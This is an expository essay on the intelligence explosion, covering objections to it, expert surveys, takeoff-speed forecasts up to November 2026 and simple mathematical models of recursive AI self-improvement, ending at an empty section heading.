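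Toby Walsh's "fast-thinking dog" argument, adapted from Vinge, is that faster chips alone will not produce intelligence. This is a good objection to inferring human-level AI from faster chips. It has less force once AI can do research, because making a researcher think a hundred times faster is far more useful than doing the same for a dog.

Walsh also points to fundamental limits. Some problems get harder so quickly as they get larger that even exponential improvement can't keep up, and others can't be solved by any computer. He concedes that AI mostly gets by with approximate methods, though these have limits too. Humans face the same limits, so their existence doesn't show how far AI could surpass us before reaching them. Yampolskiy had made similar arguments a year before Walsh. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he weighed them against the case for an explosion and leaned towards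 expecting one.

### What if intelligence is not one scale?

Saying that an AI is "more intelligent than a human" assumes that intelligence is a single quantity comparable across minds. But a calculator is better than any accountant at arithmetic and can't read a contract. If intelligence is a set of loosely related abilities, there may be no fact about when AI passes us, and no single quantity that could grow explosively.

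Chalmers answers by rebuilding the argument without the word "intelligence". He needs one ability, G, that amplifies itself, and another, H, that people care about. G might be programming skill and H some kind of reasoning. Write G(x) for how good a system x is at programming, and G′(x) for the programming skill of the best programmer that x could create. Chalmers makes two assumptions about G:

- Humans can create a better programmer than themselves, so G′(us) > G(us).
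- Among the systems that follow, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least that factor.

Let the first machine be δ times as good at programming as we are, where δ is greater than 1. By the second assumption, it can create a system at least δ times as good as itself. That system can do the same, so after n generations programming skill (G) is at least δⁿ times ours. H also rises, provided that a large enough increase in G always produces some increase in H.

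The objection about scales doesn't apply to this version, at least for abilities that people can measure. But this version still needs the proportionality thesis, which is its second assumption. It also raises a separate question, whether gains in one ability lead to gains in others. Programming skill might increase greatly while the ability to negotiate a peace treaty barely improved. Chalmers replies that the link can be indirect. Being a good designer has little to do with being happy, but it might have a lot to do with being able to design happy systems. Likewise, a system that programs superbly but negotiates badly might still be able to build one that negotiates well.

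Hutter mostly agrees with this reconstruction, but thinks that it avoids the question of what intelligence is and so can't show what a society of ultraintelligent beings would be like. That gap matters for describing the outcome, but we can ask whether some important ability will explode without first settling what intelligence is.

### Chollet on bodies, cultures and civilizations

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence can't be separated from its surroundings. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

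According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet concludes that general intelligence doesn't exist, only intelligence for particular problems. Yudkowsky answers that "all possible problems" consists mostly of patternless noise, unlike the world we live in. He gives the example of predicting tosses of a biased coin. A program that always puts the chance of heads at 73 percent is ideal for one coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule does well with any coin: after M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so four heads in a row give 5/6. If the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, a person can do better still by noticing it. Each predictor is more general than the one before, though none would beat chance on pure noise. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out AI that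 is more general than people.

Chollet also argues that more brainpower is useless without a richer environment to match. He says a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human contact never acquire language properly. Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some experience, but questions how much. He replies that people evolved with human parents always present, so there was no selection pressure to develop without them. Humans also learn to fly aeroplanes, although evolution didn't prepare them for it. If an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body, that would hardly slow an intelligence explosion.

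The argument from culture is stronger, and it again raises the doubt about Good's "any man however clever". Chollet says that superhuman AI will be created by civilization, with its books, mathematics and computers, rather than by any individual, so a single AI should be no more able than a single person to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky replies that single systems have repeatedly passed what a whole civilization had achieved. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go in three days, without any record of human games, and surpassed centuries of accumulated human skill. He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that crowds combine their intelligence rather badly.

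Both cases are games, where the rules are fixed and every result is clear. Much of science isn't like that, so the games show that Chollet's principle has exceptions, but not that AI research is one of them. A better reply is that AIs can be copied, so if it takes a community to build a better AI, a developer could run a community of AIs. They wouldn't have to rediscover human culture, since developers train large language models on an enormous written record of it.

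Chollet has one more objection, which doesn't depend on what intelligence is. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he grants that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but whose computers only partly keep up, and guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold rather than 1,000-fold. Fifty-fold would still compress a decade of research into about ten weeks. Neither man shows how tight the real bottlenecks are, which would have to be measured.

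### An explosion that grows like a city

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, share Chollet's social view of intelligence but expect an explosion. They think it will come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city", rather than from a single mind lifting itself far above everyone else. They think earlier leaps in intelligence also came from new ways of living and thinking together. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy stored knowledge outside any one head. For example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding the economy they helped to run.

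Their evidence includes experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their thinking before they answer. The text often resembles a debate between several points of view, with questions, objections and reconciliations. When the researchers deliberately strengthened this back-and-forth, the change in accuracy on hard problems led them to conclude that the debate helps cause the models' advantage. Nobody had trained the models to argue with themselves, but the habit grew when training rewarded them only for correct answers.

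This is evidence that good reasoning has a social structure, but it is weaker evidence that the next explosion will need people, because the debates take place inside one model, at computer speed, without human participants. A company that ran a million such models could have all the plurality that Evans and colleagues describe and still far outpace human researchers.

The case for an explosion doesn't depend on a single mind. Yudkowsky writes of "agencies" rather than agents to include well-coordinated groups, and Chan and colleagues describe a growing workforce of AIs. The important disagreement is whether people will stay essential to groups of humans and AIs. If every important decision has to pass through a human, the group can't move much faster than its slowest members. Evans and colleagues say that humans remain in the loop, and they want institutions with checks and balances to keep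 AI accountable. Accountability is a good reason to keep people involved, but competitors who wanted to move faster would have an incentive to leave them out.

### What is special about human level?

Walsh's best-known objection is that human intelligence is an arbitrary place for an explosion to start. Intelligence ranges from the cockroach through the mouse to us, and it varies among people, so it's unclear whether the explosion would begin when AI passes the average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus showed that we aren't at the centre of the universe and Darwin that we are close relatives of the apes, so Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is a tipping point. Defenders of the singularity answer that humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh finds this circular because it assumes that we are intelligent enough to build the machine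 that starts the explosion.

The human level matters because humans currently do the research, not because it is a natural threshold. An AI far below that level can save researchers some time. An AI as good as they are can take over the work, and then each improvement in AI also improves the workforce that will produce the next one. Chan and colleagues note that older technologies had feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. But human engineers still did much of the work, which limited how fast the loop could run. In automated AI research, the technology itself would do more of the work.

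On this account, the threshold that matters is skill at AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", and describes the point when AI can do the work of today's AI researchers as a possible critical milestone. Those researchers are then the answer to Walsh's question about which humans AI has to match.

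In his paper, Chalmers noted that the loop could in principle start below human level, with any system able to design a better one, but he found it unclear whether such a system would exist. Bostrom was firmer in 2014, writing in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the "additional profound issues" arise only with AI general enough to replace people in all areas. But if research skill is the trigger, an intelligence explosion, one of the most profound of these issues, could come well before AI is that general.

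Replacing the trigger affects any forecast, because the explosion no longer has to start after AI reaches human level. If AI masters research first, as Chan and colleagues think it may well do, the loop may already be running when AI reaches human level in general. Superintelligence could then follow very quickly, because much of the acceleration would have come earlier. But an AI that handled most office work and had poor judgment about which experiments to run would meet many definitions of human-level AI without setting off an explosion.

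AI can take over research one task at a time, so the threshold is a range rather than a single point. If AI does 90 percent of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10 percent at their old speed, research goes ten times faster. At 99 percent it goes a hundred times faster, and the human limit disappears only at 100 percent. An AI that could do nearly all of a researcher's job might therefore speed up progress greatly without starting an intelligence explosion, and automating the last few tasks could matter more than automating all the earlier ones.

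The narrower trigger also makes the size of the outcome less certain. An explosion that begins with AI research first produces better AI researchers. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general. It would reach superintelligence only if its research skill carried over to other fields, or if the AI researchers could build systems that master those fields. A laboratory might run a million copies of the world's best AI researcher and still have no AI that could persuade a jury, unless those copies could work out how to build one.

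## How soon do its proponents say it will follow?

A forecast of the intelligence singularity includes a start date, when AI reaches human level or takes over AI research, and an interval between then and the arrival of superintelligence. Headlines usually merge the two. For example, two people might both expect superintelligence in 2035. If one expects human-level AI in 2034 followed by a year of explosive progress, and the other expects it in 2027 followed by eight years of steady improvement, only the first expects anything like an explosion.

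The interval also depends on which event the forecaster counts from, so forecasters who expect the same events can report different intervals. Suppose AI masters programming in 2028, AI research in 2029 and everything else in 2030, and superintelligence arrives in 2031. The interval is three years counted from programming, two from AI research, or one from everything else.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

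In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. This prediction gives a date for a machine already far above human level, but not the time between AI passing human intelligence and an intelligence explosion.

Vinge was more careful about dates, because a fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same kind of claim for thirty years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mostly on the steady growth of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years away from the raw power of the brain, which gives a similar range of 2002 to 2032.

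Vinge was vaguer about the interval. He wrote that the human era would end "shortly after" the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, but he answered only with an analogy to the rise of humankind. He came closest to a prediction when he wrote that the change would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, which rules out very little because the Industrial Revolution took several decades.

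In 1999 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and he has kept to that date ever since, as the forecasting group AI Futures Project notes in *AI Futures Model* (2025). His 2005 book put the Singularity in 2045, when he expected people to create machine intelligence a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He also argued that machines would far surpass humans soon after matching them, which implies that a single AI far above any human would arrive well before 2045. The sixteen years between his two dates are mostly the time he expected computing power to take to reach the billionfold total.

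### Hours, months or decades

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom introduced the standard terms for the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, which he called the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff less likely than the other two.

These words have since changed meaning. The AI Futures Project calls a takeoff fast if it takes less than a year, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Hardly any of the forecasts below are fast in his sense. When experts now predict a "fast takeoff", they usually mean one that lasts several hundred times longer than a single afternoon.

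Yudkowsky once defended something close to Bostrom's fast takeoff. In 2008 he and Hanson debated the question on the blog they then shared, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself over weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else in the world. He thought this could happen inside a single project, because a few deep insights into how minds work might be enough. Hanson also expected very rapid growth after human-level AI, as in his model of brain emulations. But he thought intelligence consists mostly of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which firms would develop separately and sell to each other. He therefore expected much of the economy to grow together, with no single machine getting far ahead of the others.

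Much of their dispute therefore concerned how concentrated an explosion would be, as well as how long it would last. The development of AI since then looks more like Hanson's picture. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* (2026) that researchers usually scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again, and that someone only occasionally has an idea that changes the field. But this describes how people have improved AI, so it is weaker evidence about what AI would do once it could improve itself, which was the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

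In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output instead of intelligence. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the present rate, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. His main reason was that inventions rarely arrive in perfect form. He expected someone to build an AI that is good at improving AI before anyone builds one that is superb at it, and the earlier AI would already have made the world change faster. Yudkowsky's side replied that some abilities stay nearly useless until the last missing piece is in place. For example, humans have built cities and chimpanzees have not, although the difference between their brains is modest.

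### What surveys of experts found

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) contains the best-known survey question on how soon AI would go from human level to far beyond it. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered. They defined human-level AI as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Half the respondents thought such AI was at least as likely as not to exist by 2040. Respondents were then asked to assume that it would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that date and within thirty years.

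| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 10% | 75% |

These figures are medians, so the typical respondent placed most of the probability between two and thirty years. The typical expert of 2013 therefore rejected the intelligence singularity if "soon" means within two years, but accepted it if "soon" means within a generation. The mean answer for two years was 19 percent, almost double the median, so a minority thought a very quick takeoff much more likely than the rest did.

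Müller and Bostrom summarize the result by saying that experts expect superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. The second group, which made up over 40 percent of the replies, raised the overall figure considerably. Its members had come to conferences on the assumption that general AI was the right goal. Only 29 of the hundred most cited authors replied, and they gave a 50 percent chance. People who find the question silly are probably less likely to answer a survey about it.

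Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues put a similar question to a larger and more uniform sample. In 2016 they surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their question started from a much higher level of AI, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years later was again 10 percent. The median estimate for explosive technological improvement worldwide within those two years was 20 percent.

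Their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers also included a question about the feedback loop. It presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. Slightly more than half of those who got this question gave the argument about an even chance or better of being right. Many researchers therefore found the mechanism plausible, but the question starts from AI that already does nearly all research, so they could agree without predicting a date.

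Researchers' answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. The AI Futures Project points out that in the same 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for machines that could fully automate every occupation was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had no settled forecast. Their estimates of how soon an intelligence explosion would follow are probably no more reliable than their estimates of when AI will pass human intelligence.

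Interviews cover fewer people but give them time to think. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, each time faster and better than before, until the process sustained itself without people.

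Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described much the same route, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over pieces of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects alone. Their predictions diverged after that point, including on how quickly anything would happen. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. People at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

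That divide is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased systems and recent progress firsthand, but they also work for firms that have to impress investors, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to take such jobs. Academics told Field and colleagues about an opposite pressure in their field, where people who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots. The study shows where researchers begin to disagree, but it did not collect estimates of the interval, so it does not show how long the typical researcher expects a takeoff to take.

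### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most influential recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. A summary on the EA Forum, *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*, lists the milestones: a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligence, all within months of each other. In the scenario, this sequence starts in early 2027 and ends the same year.

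Kokotajlo later said that the group already expected a later date than the 2027 in the title when the scenario came out, in remarks that appear in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, co-author Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2034. He is unsure how soon an intelligence explosion would follow. Self-improvement might fizzle out for lack of computing power, or it might "go vertical", and he doesn't think anyone knows which.

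In December 2025 the group replaced the calculations behind the scenario with a new *AI Futures Model*. Its main milestones have fairly exact definitions:

- An *automated coder* can replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of the company's AI research, including the choice of experiments, and makes its human researchers obsolete.
- *Superintelligence* is as far above the best humans as twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

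Under the central assumptions of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from a weaker effect of early automation. In the old model, the forecasters had unknowingly assumed that AI research does not get harder as it advances, and a bug exaggerated how much partial automation would help. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added about another. Revised estimates of various trends accounted for the rest. Little of the change came from events in the meantime, so readers of the first model should have treated its dates as rough.

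The new model also lengthened the interval between an automated coder and superintelligence. Lifland's version gave a 26 percent chance that it would be less than a year and a 43 percent chance that it would be less than three. Lifland, a leading proponent, raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out what AI might contribute to chip production and the wider economy. That still left a 40 percent chance that superintelligence would take more than three years to follow, or would not follow at all.

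In the model, simulations in which AI masters programming early also tend to have quick takeoffs, because both depend on how much AI is assumed to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is real. If AI masters programming late, companies will have far more computing power by then, which might make the takeoff quick as well.

Over the next year the dates moved back towards the present. In April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had become able to complete longer programming tasks sooner than they had expected. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly but admitted a serious weakness in the method: nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programming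 staff, or even whether any length would be enough.

### Starting the clock at automated research

Several forecasters now start from the automation of AI research rather than human-level AI, because research skill is what could set off the loop. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought assumed that AI could already do all AI research and asked how much progress would follow from better software alone. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

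Three years of progress can be a lot. According to figures Clark collected, in 2022 AI could complete tasks that would take a skilled person about 30 seconds, with 50 percent reliability. By 2025, that had risen to tasks of about six hours. But Davidson and Houlden estimate the time needed for a given amount of progress, rather than the time needed to reach superintelligence. Whether three more years' worth of progress would make an automated researcher far better than the best humans depends on how much progress that requires, which their estimate doesn't cover.

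Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research, the returns to research effort stayed at recent estimates and nothing else slowed progress. At that speed, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. Each of those conditions could fail, and Chan and colleagues don't offer the result as a prediction. It shows only what would follow from the evidence on one factor.

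Clark forecasts when this process might start, but not how soon an intelligence explosion would follow. He gives about a 60 percent chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor, with no human involved, by the end of 2028, and a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027. His estimate for 2027 is lower because he has doubts about AI's creativity. He thinks AI can already do most of the engineering but has not yet produced the kind of original idea that occasionally transforms the field. If automated research has not arrived by the end of 2028, he says he will conclude that the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix.

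The companies' own dates are also start dates. OpenAI aims by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Such dates are goals, and a company can announce one for reasons other than accuracy, though OpenAI has considerable influence over whether it meets its goal.

### November 2026

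On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that Anthropic's AI was improving at about twice its historical rate. METR thought that AI itself accounted for most of the increase. Within two weeks, several well-known forecasters had moved their predicted dates earlier. According to the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton 2026), an article on the military news site Defense One, experts said superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

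The AI Futures Project made the most detailed revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

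They reached this conclusion in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September 2027. The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated points to late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the simulations that match the observed speed-up, gives February 2027. These dates support each other less than they appear to, because the methods draw largely on data about one company, and the method that uses employees' impressions gives the latest date.

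The new forecasts also imply a short interval. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If that happens and the superhuman researcher arrives during 2027, only months would separate AI that can do all AI research from AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as the top experts. They define superintelligence as a further step, and cite a simple model by Davidson in which it arrives in about a year, but only if software improvements are enough to keep progress accelerating. Much of the disagreement is about whether they would be.

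Paul Christiano's change of tone surprised people more, since he had been the best-known defender of a slow takeoff. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says Christiano now thinks there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes this summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

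Christiano's argument rests partly on a comparison with mathematics. He said that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He conceded that machine learning is messier and its experiments need more computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention. The comparison shows that research in a field can speed up suddenly once AI is good enough at it. It is a less certain guide to AI research, because mathematicians can check a proof without training a new model.

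Christiano may not have abandoned his slow takeoff, because superintelligence in 2027 would not necessarily contradict it. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double over four years before it doubled within a single year, a prediction that did not mention superintelligence. World output has grown far too slowly to double in the four years to 2027, so superintelligence that year would arrive before the four-year doubling. But if it had to wait for factories and power stations, output might still double over four years before it doubled in one.

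Some people changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks many people overreacted to METR's report, partly because they hadn't taken the companies' earlier statements seriously. He also complains that people talk about "timelines" without saying which event they are predicting. The event could be AI that can do AI research, AI that can do everything, visible effects on the physical world, or the point after which people can no longer change course, and these might be years apart.

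### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Start of the clock | When it starts | Finish | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Machine far above any human | Probably before 2001 | Human intelligence "left far behind" | None given |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | End of the human era | "Shortly after" |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Machine intelligence a billion times all human intelligence of 2005 | 16 years |
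| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 (medians) | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | Even odds by 2040 | AI greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 (medians) | AI does every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by about 2061 | AI vastly better at all tasks | 10% within 2 years |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 (a scenario) | Superhuman coder | Early 2027 | Superintelligence | Less than a year |
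| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | AI does all AI research | None given | More than 3 years of progress | About 60% within a year |
| Lifland in *AI Futures Model*, 2025 | Automated coder | Early 2030s | Superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Clark, 2026 | AI trains its successor alone | About 60% by the end of 2028 | None given | None given |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI does all AI research | Possibly within a few years | Progress ten times faster | About 1.5 years, if returns hold |
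| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | AI matches top experts at nearly everything | Months, by implication |

The start dates in the table have generally moved closer over the years, but the intervals have not shortened in the same way. Vinge wrote in terms of months in 1993, and in December 2025 Lifland gave a 40 percent chance of more than three years. Some of the apparent shortening occurs because several of the newest forecasts end at faster progress or expert-level AI rather than superintelligence.

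### Which predictions can anyone score yet?

Good's prediction failed, because the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Moravec's first prediction, made in 1988, also failed. He had predicted human-level AI by 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040.

Vinge has done better. He was right that nothing would happen before 2005, and his outer limit of 2030 is still four years away. But he opened his essay with a bolder prediction, that we would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". That period ended in 2023 without an AI that was superhuman in general. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 looked eccentric in 1999 and is now fairly ordinary. The AI Futures Project thinks he and others who compared computers with the brain have a surprisingly good record, at least next to their contemporaries.

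Some forecasts were too cautious. According to Müller and Bostrom's review of earlier polls, attendees at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence gave AI even odds of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030. Language models did so years early. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's own survey gave a median chance of 10 percent to human-level AI by 2022. It didn't arrive, as one would expect at those odds, so we can learn almost nothing about the respondents' judgment from that result.

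The clearest recent test is the speed of AI research in 2026, which most specialist forecasters underestimated. The AI Futures model gave the observed speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lifland and colleagues calculate that actual progress is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though their December 2025 model had pushed the scenario's dates back by several years. These comparisons all depend on METR's estimate, however, and METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true overall speed-up, from all causes, were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

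The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher can be checked at the end of 2027, Clark's a year later, and Kurzweil's and Vinge's in 2029 and 2030. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #194* against treating a quiet 2027 as proof that the forecasters were fools, since even a well-judged median should turn out too early half the time. The forecasters should still lose some credibility if the event doesn't happen. Suppose one person gave it a 65 percent chance and another gave it 45 percent. Someone who had trusted them equally should then trust the second about one and a half times as much as the first, because the second had given a 55 percent chance to it not happening and the first only 35 percent.

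All of these tests concern the start date or the approach to it. Nobody can score a forecast of how long the explosion takes until AI has taken over AI research or reached human level, so even forecasters with an excellent record on dates have no record on this. They have had to estimate it from models of how research speeds up when AI does it.

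## Do the mathematical models give a date?

The simplest of these models is Hutter's "speed explosion". If AI takes over the research that doubles computing speed every two years, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, and computers reach infinite speed after four years. Ord traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff, an American AI pioneer who published a version of it in 1985.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed slower hardware and a gradual start. In his model the price of computing halves every four years at first, and AI joins the human researchers bit by bit, as fast as someone pays for it. There are two rules:

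- The research community, people and machines together, grows in proportion to yearly spending on AI computers and to the computing power that a dollar buys.
- The larger the community, the faster the price of computing falls. With twice as many researchers, it halves in two years instead of four.

The two rules reinforce each other, so the community reaches infinite size on a definite date at any level of spending. If the yearly budget could buy, at starting prices, the equivalent of all human computer scientists, this takes about four and a half years. It takes 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21 and a half with a hundredth, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

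Solomonoff also used the model to estimate a date. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. By 2025 they would cost 100 million dollars altogether. Someone who then spent ten million a year would reach the "infinity point" about 11 years later, in 2036, provided that people had worked out the software by then. He didn't believe in the infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. But he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

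In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) found infinities just as hard to avoid. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people produce knowledge at a steady pace, speed doubles at regular intervals, as it long had. If computers produce the knowledge, and faster computers produce it faster, speed becomes infinite on a definite date. Moravec thought his first assumption too generous, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, so he weakened it step by step. The singularity disappeared only when he assumed that speed rises in proportion to knowledge, and it returned when he also let the number of computers grow.

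The programmer Hal Finney objected that knowledge probably wouldn't keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and large numbers of computers and people are hard to coordinate. Robin Hanson quoted him in *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), a mailing list message. Recent models account for this objection from the start.

### An equation with diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues borrow an equation from the economics of innovation:

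dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work a fixed set of chips can do with it.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) measures what extra labour achieves. Doubling E makes progress 2^λ times as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the next 1 percent gain takes 2^β times as much work at a given level of staffing.

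Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so E rises in step with A. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives the standard equation for an intelligence explosion:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+e), where e = λ − β

The constant c sets the starting pace. Most authors report the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. In terms of r, e = β(r − 1).

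The sign of e determines what kind of progress follows. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β, so the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^e.

- If e is positive (r above 1), labour outruns difficulty. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a definite date.
- If e is zero (r exactly 1), the two effects cancel. Every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
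- If e is negative (r below 1), each doubling takes longer than the last. The software keeps improving, but progress fades.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three fields of AI research, which make r about 1.386 and e about 0.39. With these values, each doubling of A makes the workforce 2.64 times as productive and ideas 2.01 times as hard to find. Progress is then 1.31 times as fast, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

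A λ of 1.40 is odd. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, but at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Solomonoff expected something like this of machines, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas much more fully than human colleagues can. But the estimates are based on human researchers, so his reason doesn't explain them.

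### A worked example

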